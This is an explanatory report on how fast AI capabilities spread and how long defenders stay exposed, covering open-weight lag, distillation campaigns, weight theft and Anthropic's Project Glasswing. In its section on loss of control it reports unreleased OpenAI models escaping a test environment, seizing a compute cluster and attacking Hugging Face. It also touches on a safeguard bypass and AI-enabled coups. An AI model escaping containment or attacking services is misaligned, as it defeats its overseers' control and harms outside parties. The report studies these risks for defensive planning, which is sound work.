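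*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a simulated contest over software flaws. An attacker only has to find a flaw and build a working attack, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The simulation fixed installation speed at about 63 days for full coverage, whichever AI model the two sides used.

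When both sides moved from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent (from 0.27 to 0.34 on the simulation's scale) and the defender was hardly better off. When only the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one model behind, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's losses fell by more than a quarter. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the estimates of how well each model attacks and defends came from a language model playing five security experts. It is more certain that, if installation takes a fixed time, giving both sides the same faster tools can help the attacker more.

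AI could still shrink the window if it sped up all the defenders' work. In the original example, doubling the speed of both research and defence would halve D and L, cutting the window from 3 months to 1.5. Whether AI helps defenders overall therefore depends on how much of their work it speeds up and whether they get it before attackers do.

The answer depends on the danger. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that a few weeks' lead may have been enough for the makers of important software to deal with the flaws Mythos could find. Vaccines, protective stockpiles and sturdier infrastructure take far longer. If D is one month and L is normally nine, research could become eight times as fast without opening a window. If D is 36 months, the window is already 27 months at the normal pace, and doubling the speed of research raises it to 31.5. For biological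 threats, the world may be badly exposed well before any company reaches an acceleration threshold.

### When new threats arrive before the last one is fixed

So far defenders have had only one capability to deal with. Faster research would also bring new capabilities more often, and the same engineers, regulators and health officials might have to handle all of them.

Suppose one team handles a certain kind of threat, taking 12 months each time, and a new threat normally appears every 12 months. The team just keeps up, with an exposure window of 3 months for each threat. If research doubles in speed everywhere, a new threat appears every 6 months and spreads after 4.5. The team falls further behind each time:

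| Threat | Appears (month) | Team starts (month) | Spreads (month) | Defence ready (month) | Exposure window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Second | 6 | 12 | 10.5 | 24 | 13.5 |
| Third | 12 | 24 | 16.5 | 36 | 19.5 |
| Fourth | 18 | 36 | 22.5 | 48 | 25.5 |

Working 1.6 times as fast is no longer enough. It brings the first window back to 3 months, but the team still needs 7.5 months for each threat and a new one arrives every 6, so later windows grow to 4.5 months, then 6, and so on. The team has to work twice as fast to stop the backlog from growing. Hiring a second team would also stop it, but each threat would still have a window of 7.5 months, because having two teams doesn't finish any single job sooner.

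The backlog could become much worse. In the most worrying scenarios IFP considers, jumps in ability as large as the one to Mythos happen every week or even every day. If each jump took one team a year to deal with, weekly jumps would require about 52 teams working at once. Toner, who favours adaptation over permanent restrictions, is pessimistic about a world that within a few years faces several new kinds of misuse along with economic and political upheaval.

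Some defences work against many threats, so fewer separate defences are needed. Toner's examples include a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Officials can also start on these before they know which threat will come first. This makes broad defences especially valuable when research is accelerating, though developing a universal flu vaccine is a hard scientific problem.

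### When only the leader speeds up

The exposure window grows in these examples because everyone's research accelerates. If only the leading company speeds up and it keeps its discoveries secret, the window can shrink.

Suppose the leader would normally develop a hacking ability in 12 months and its rivals in 21, the original lag of 9 months. If the leader's research doubles in speed, it develops the ability in 6 months while its rivals still take 21, so the lag grows to 15 months. Defenders who need 12 months to prepare, and are told as soon as the leader has the ability, finish three months before the rivals have it. For an ability that would have taken the leader 24 months and its rivals 33, the same doubling increases the lag from 9 months to 21.

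Pilz and colleagues give some reasons to expect a lead like this. Large developers hire many of the best researchers and increasingly keep their methods to themselves. In 2019 OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost none about GPT-4. Recursive self-improvement could widen the lead further. But discoveries can leak, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers.

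Defenders benefit from the longer lag only if the leader tells them what is coming. If it stays silent for 9 months of the 15-month lag, the exposure window is 9 + 12 − 15 = 6 months, twice as long as before the speedup. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that companies may have reasons to stay silent. An executive who expects bad news to trigger a sudden government ban may hesitate to report a dangerous biological ability, particularly if no rule requires it.

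Governments may not find out for themselves either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model to outsiders. A leading developer that uses its best models mainly for research could go a long time without triggering those duties.

A growing lead also makes everyone else more dependent on one company. Hospitals, rival firms and perhaps governments would have to rely on it for the best defensive tools, while its models pulled further ahead of anything they could build or buy.

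### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats D and L as known, but nobody can predict either exactly. Uncertainty makes the expected exposure longer, because a delay can add months to the window but an early finish can't take it below zero. If D and L vary randomly as Commey assumes, with averages of 12 and 9 months, defenders finish first about 43% of the time. The average window is still almost 7 months, more than twice the 3 months the formula gives for those averages. Halving the average lag reduces the defenders' chance of finishing first to about 27%.

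It also assumes that a capability spreads to everyone on the same day. In practice, a foreign intelligence service may get it long before a small criminal gang, and a hospital may get it later than either. Commey shows that when access is uneven, withholding a model can delay defenders more than the most skilled attackers. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, keeping a new one from the public doesn't weaken that state but may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

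This isn't a general argument for releasing models openly. In one of Commey's examples, attackers would take five years on average to find a substitute, and defenders would take eight months. After a year, open release would have added about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'. Open release could also give the model to many less skilled attackers who couldn't otherwise get it.

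Two windows of exposure can be equally long but lead to very different amounts of damage. Schneier (2001), in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, described the "window of exposure" for a software flaw as the area under a graph of danger over time. Three months in which a handful of experts can use a hacking tool are less dangerous than three months in which anyone can. Defenders can also reduce the damage without shortening the window. A hospital with backup power and a well-rehearsed recovery plan can still be attacked, but a successful attack will harm fewer patients. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures remedies, and distinguish them from measures that discourage an attack or stop it from succeeding.

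Some capabilities may have no workable defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. D is then infinite, and the exposure window never closes once the capability has spread. A longer lag only postpones the danger, unless it gives somebody time to invent a defence or governments time to agree on lasting controls. Toner's case against permanent restrictions is weakest here, because it relies on societies being able to adapt. But the technical problem she describes remains, because the capability still gets cheaper to reproduce every year.

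### Whose readiness limits each risk?

The exposure window concerns misuse after a capability spreads. Automated AI R&D also raises the risks that a company loses control of its models or gains too much power. Different people have to be ready for each of these three risks.

**Loss of control inside the company** depends first on the developer. IFP reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The models had not spread to any other developer, so a long diffusion lag would not have protected these services, but better containment and monitoring at OpenAI could have. Outside readiness still matters as a second line of defence, because a well-secured service is harder for an escaped model to damage.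 But Toner doubts that adaptation would work against models more capable than people, since societies have no experience of anything similar.

People can also lose control of AI outside the laboratory. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies handing more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, until people can no longer oversee the important ones. The institutions that use AI would have to prevent this themselves, for instance by requiring a person to approve high-stakes decisions.

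**Misuse after a capability spreads** depends mainly on the ecosystem. The developer can give defenders more time, but the defenders have to use it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), efforts to make societies more resilient to AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and planning responses to cyberattacks, are uneven and largely untested. Officials therefore have little evidence about how large D is for most threats, and they can't calculate an exposure window without D. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes first defining the shock a society should be able to withstand, then identifying the abilities and resources that affect how well it would cope.

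**Concentration of power** depends on whether anyone can check the leading company. Even if a developer has excellent security and well-behaved models, its leaders could use those models to gain power over everyone else. *AI-enabled coups* warns that executives or officials might claim exclusive access to the best models on grounds of security or productivity. In its most extreme scenario, millions of superintelligent AI systems help one person seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that rapid acceleration inside a company could let it build up power without outsiders noticing, which could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

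That danger is speculative, as IFP acknowledges, and would require a much larger lead than any company is known to have. But it puts two kinds of preparation in conflict. Keeping a powerful model secret and tightly guarded gives hospitals more time to repair their systems, but makes it harder for courts, legislators and rivals to see what the company is doing with it. Confidential reports to a government could ease the conflict if the government can understand them and its officials aren't themselves seeking exclusive control.

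## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach other developers and the public?

The hospital example assumed a diffusion lag of nine months. By most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models were four to ten months behind the best closed ones, so nine months was near the optimistic end of that range. Rival developers can benefit much sooner, because they can use a new model for their own research on the day it comes out and start collecting its outputs for training within a day.

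Anthropic's February risk report lists ways its work speeds up other developers, including distillation of its models, leaks of its intellectual property, and rivals studying Claude to learn how to improve their own models. Anthropic also wrote that its commercial success draws investment into the whole industry and that reserving computing capacity encourages suppliers to build more. According to Mowshowitz, the August report also discusses rivals who use Claude to develop their own AI.

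Anthropic acknowledges that even if its safeguards keep the direct risks of its own models low, it may be helping others build similarly dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It treats this as a caveat to its low risk ratings, but finds the effect hard to quantify. It is also unsure whether speeding up AI development overall does more harm than good. Faster development gives the world less time to adapt and regulate, but it might help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states, and very advanced AI might arrive before computing hardware is plentiful enough to make progress even faster.

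### Open-weight releases

Open-weight models are widely used. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). That ranking overstates their share of the market, since most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through OpenRouter.

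The safeguards on these models are uneven even before anyone removes them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

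Defenders can use open weights too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when the escaped OpenAI models attacked it. It also quotes the objection that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

A developer that keeps its own weights private can only try to delay the day when a rival publishes an equally capable model.

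### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index that day and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025.

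The measured lag depends on how "significantly better" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher score outright, the lag is six months.

Other testers have compared individual models or particular skills. CAISI did so for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate October estimate for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret ones.

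| Measured by | Period or model | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall ability | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
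| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Private tests | 8 to 10 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do this more aggressively. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. Yet on GPQA Diamond, a public test of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both scored about 91%. Scores that high leave little room for a better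 model to do better, so easy tests also make the gap look smaller. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes a similar discrepancy for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse in CAISI's private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

The lag also depends on the skill and its difficulty. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow hacking tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

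Most of these figures measure the backward-looking gap, which is the age of the best closed model that today's best open-weight model can match. Defenders need the forward-looking gap, which is how long others will take to match today's best closed model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 warns against confusing the two. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind, and the leader has spent those six months improving at twice the old pace. If open-weight developers improve at the old pace, they will need 12 months to match the leader's current model, although the backward-looking gap is only six months.

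Something like this may have happened in hacking. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was four months old, but in those four months Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever recorded. Nobody could tell from the four-month lag when open-weight models would make the same jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was still well below the newest leading models.

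The public gap also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of progress but suspects this is an underestimate. When a company uses a model privately, the true diffusion lag is longer than the public gap.

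### Distillation

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. To distill another developer's model, they send it large numbers of prompts and train their own model on the answers. The most valuable material is usually the step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that how much the copy gains depends partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it has for training.

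Anthropic's August risk report defines a distillation attack more narrowly, as the "unauthorized, systematic extraction of a model's output transcripts" to train a separate model, by someone who gets around controls such as regional restrictions and breaks Anthropic's usage policy. According to a security blog's commentary on the report, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an attack succeeds if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and training on them really improves the separate model's performance as an agent in coding, hacking or biology.

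Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns against Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to produce scores for reinforcement learning, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

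Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. It matched some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own records. Google has also reported the problem, saying it disrupted attempts to copy Gemini's reasoning that involved more than 100,000 prompts (The Hacker News, 2026).

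How much the copying helped is harder to determine. Anthropic claims that the accused companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and uses this to argue for controls on chip exports, which it already supported. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds the evidence more mixed. It estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training. That is about 7,700 tokens per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were about as long, it collected just over a billion tokens. Other developers have used about 4 billion to distill DeepSeek's own R1 model, so DeepSeek's campaign looks too small to explain much of its progress, unless the grading was unusually valuable.

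Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of broad ability with several times less computing power. It can save much more on a narrow skill, but the copy is often weaker elsewhere. When researchers distilled R1 into smaller models, a copy with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%. On hard science questions, it scored only 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%. Training on copied answers is also not enough to make a model reason well across many kinds of task. For that, the developer probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

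A developer can make its outputs less useful for copying its models' abilities. Anthropic shows users summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and has a smaller model paraphrase much of what Claude writes between tool calls. Base models that Anthropic trained on the altered transcripts improved clearly less at coding and hacking than those trained on the originals, but the results in biology were mixed. The company calls its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

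Because of these defences, honest users see less of how Claude reached an answer. In June, Anthropic apologised for secretly degrading Claude Fable 5's answers when it suspected distillation, according to Goargula AI News (2026). Researchers had objected that this could corrupt their evaluations. Anthropic switched to openly handing such requests to a weaker model. Outside testing helps everyone else learn which capabilities to prepare for, so a safeguard that delays the spread of capabilities but hinders this testing may leave defenders no better off.

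### Theft of model weights

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want chemical or biological weapons. Someone who stole the model could run it without those safeguards.

Theft is also the hardest channel for outsiders to measure. An intelligence service that steals a model has no reason to publish it, so the theft would not appear in any comparison of open and closed models. The diffusion lag could be close to zero for one hostile state while the public gap stayed at six months.

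Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal gangs, activist hackers and corporate spies. They include limiting how much data can leave its systems, which slows the copying of very large files, and requiring two people to approve access to the model weights. rud.is notes that the protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown attack methods, and that Anthropic thinks no leading developer can currently stop these attackers. Anthropic recommends stricter protections than these for companies past the acceleration threshold.

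As Anthropic blocks distillation and checks its customers more carefully, stealing the weights could become a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model. Thieves may not even need the weights. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a software flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and no weights leaked. Mowshowitz thinks the main danger was that someone could have used the access for distillation.

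### Ideas and staff

Research ideas spread through papers, gossip and people who change jobs. Sometimes rivals only need to learn that something is possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to work through problems in long chains of reasoning, several other developers built similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. With little public information, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

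Epoch AI still doubts that copied ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. Rivals also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, use much more computing power for experiments than for training their final models, so they can't copy everything. The leaders can also learn from their rivals' published work.

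Such delays and copying may explain why the gap widens and narrows. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one developer leaps ahead, then others work out how and catch up. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight answer to OpenAI's reasoning models.

Developers can slow the spread of their capabilities by keeping their methods secret and paying staff enough to stay. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But researchers who take ideas to a new employer can also take safety methods. Anthropic publishes most of its safety research and tries to make safeguards cheap enough for other developers to adopt. If other developers adopt them, the next company to reach a dangerous capability may be better prepared for it, and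 keeping safety research secret would delay that preparation.

### Rivals that use the model for research

A rival can benefit from a model without copying it, by paying for access and having it write code, run experiments and analyse the results. In February, Anthropic expected other leading AI developers to be among the heavy users of Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz notes that some companies use Claude to develop competing models even though Anthropic's terms forbid it.

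Releasing a model is the most direct way for a speedup at one company to spread to other companies. If a model makes Anthropic's engineers much faster, it probably helps engineers elsewhere as soon as they can use it. They may gain less, since they lack Anthropic's internal tools and its experience with the model. The difference is hard to measure from outside because companies rarely publish what their staff use or how much faster they work.

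Anthropic uses its models internally before it releases them, which gives it a short head start. It can extend this lead by withholding a model, as it has with Model 2. It has also restricted Fable 5's help with building leading language models, which affected about 0.03% of the model's traffic. A stricter filter would be difficult to design because much of this work looks like ordinary programming. For example, someone fixing a data-processing program could be working for a rival AI company or a hospital.

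### Investment

When one developer shows that a new kind of model works and that customers will pay for it, investors give its rivals more money. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Z.ai's value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July.

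No one can tell how much of this money any single company attracted, because investors respond to the whole industry, and Z.ai's own models may explain much of its rise. Competition can have a similar effect without new investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead has pushed OpenAI in particular to work harder.

A developer has little control over this channel. Even perfect security for its model weights would not stop investors from noticing its revenue. It could keep its best results quiet, but defenders would then lose the early notice they need.

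### How lack of computing power slows the spread

Most developers trying to catch up have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The measured lags are shorter than a tenfold gap in resources would suggest. At the ninefold annual gain in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a lag of four to eight months corresponds to only about a two- to fourfold difference. If rivals have a tenth of the leader's resources, they must be making up the rest, perhaps by distilling, borrowing ideas or working more efficiently. That fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces the resources needed several-fold, but not tenfold. This comparison is rough because companies divide their computing power differently between research, training and serving customers.

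Chinese developers are especially short of chips, because American export controls limit what they can buy and Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity as equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The group's November comparison puts that at only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. But it found in June that the record capacity for a single site had been doubling every seven months, and if that continues, the record will more than quadruple over the same period. Horinger is only one of China's sites, however, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad or use smuggled chips.

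Smuggling alone probably wouldn't close the gap. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and its chips get less computing out of each unit of memory than Nvidia's do. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Lack of computing power has kept Chinese developers from taking the lead, but defenders can't expect it to give them years to prepare.

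### Does automated research spread as easily as hacking skill?

An attacker may need only one working copy of a model to hack a hospital. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home computer match the performance of the best models within a year. A company that wants to automate AI research needs far more hardware, because it has to run thousands of agents and their experiments.

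This could make a shortage of computing power more damaging than it is now. Under the simple assumption from earlier that research labour and computing power matter equally to finding better algorithms, a rival with equally good researchers but a tenth of the leader's computing power makes discoveries at about 32% of the leader's rate (the square root of 0.1). If AI agents replace the researchers at both companies, the rival can run only a tenth as many agents. It then has a tenth of the labour as well as a tenth of the computing power for experiments, so its rate falls to 10% of the leader's.

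The model leaves out copying, and real companies could shift computing power between agents and experiments. But the basic point is consistent with Epoch AI's expectation that AI-assisted research could widen the lead of companies with the most computing power, even if the gap in computing power stays the same. A criminal gang could also do only limited research with stolen weights, because it couldn't run them at that scale. A state with large data centres could do much more.

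The skills involved can still spread quickly. Coding and tool use, two of the main targets of the distillation campaigns, are a large part of what an automated engineer does. Research discoveries can spread even faster than the ability to make them. A leading developer might run thousands of failed experiments to find a better training method, while a rival that learns of the method has to test only that one. So a company without the hardware to automate its own research could still benefit from another developer's automated research a few months later.

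Whether the leaders will pull away therefore depends on both how much hardware they have and how well they keep their discoveries secret. So far, Epoch AI has found that the overall gap between open and closed models grew from 3 months to 4, but AISI has found that the gap in hacking shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7.

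## What happened when Anthropic held back Mythos so that others could prepare?

In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public for nine weeks and gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic was acting on ecosystem readiness, and enough figures are public to assess the results.

The danger from Claude Mythos Preview was its hacking ability. The case can show how long a withheld ability takes to spread and how much defenders repair in the meantime, which are the two main quantities in the exposure window. It can't show how a research speedup plays out, because Anthropic didn't think AI had caused the jump to this model. Giving defenders early access is also harder to repeat for other dangers. Defenders can use a hacking model to protect against hacking, but sharing a model that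 speeds up AI research early would mostly help rival developers and shorten the diffusion lag.

### From restriction to general release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan a general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company held the model back because the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because less careful developers would soon have similar models. Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

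Project Glasswing, the early-access programme, began with eleven partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had mostly lacked (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

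One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

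Anthropic had made general release depend on better safeguards, rather than on defenders finishing a set number of repairs. It restricted the model because the world was unprepared, but released it once it judged its own filters good enough. A hospital supplier that joined on June 2 had a week's head start on the public release. As long as the filters held, however, it kept its lead over attackers until somebody published a comparable model without such filters.

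The American government doubted the filters, and on June 12 it barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the apparent reason was a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that the bypass had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first restored Mythos access to more than 100 American companies and agencies, then relaxed the controls on June 30. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, but for some days defenders' access to the newest one depended partly on their nationality.

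### How large was the jump?

The delay mattered only if Mythos Preview could do things that attackers' existing tools could not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) treats finding a flaw and building a working attack on it as separate skills. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of attack-building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

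OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, was two to three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had called it equal to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traces part of the disagreement to an early version of Mythos Preview that scored close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

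Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were spending far more to find them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) flatly rejected the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

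If the sceptics are right that attackers could already find flaws with public models, the restriction mainly denied attackers an easier way to turn those flaws into working attacks. That still helps, because an attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it.

### How much did defenders repair?

By May 22, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times as many patches as usual.

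Outsiders can't see most of what the partners repaired in their own products. They can follow the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself, because Anthropic publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early numbers of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones:

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
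|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. The unpatched backlog tripled. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if no new reports arrived. That estimate is probably too high, because some reports are false alarms or duplicates and others describe flaws that hardly matter.

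*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, brought the criticism to a wider audience. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German commentary, found that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. The larger figure is the better measure of repair, but even by that count, 88% of the reported flaws remain unpatched.

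Human review is the slowest step before a report goes out. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those reviewed as real flaws. Anthropic had not yet found time to report many of the flaws that it and the firms had confirmed. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered free scans to maintainers, who would check the results themselves. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything.

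This shifted the queue to volunteers, some of whom had asked Anthropic in May to slow down. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen described no security flaw, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided. KIberblick reports that curl now takes low- and medium-severity reports only in public because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves maintainers time, but attackers can read about those flaws before a patch exists.

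A patch also protects nobody until users install it. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but it gave that figure in May, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slow cases. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the rating agency Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

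### Attacks and hurried patches

The Glasswing flaws are a small part of a much larger increase. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the figure for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before. Because the total has doubled, attackers are exploiting roughly twice as many flaws.

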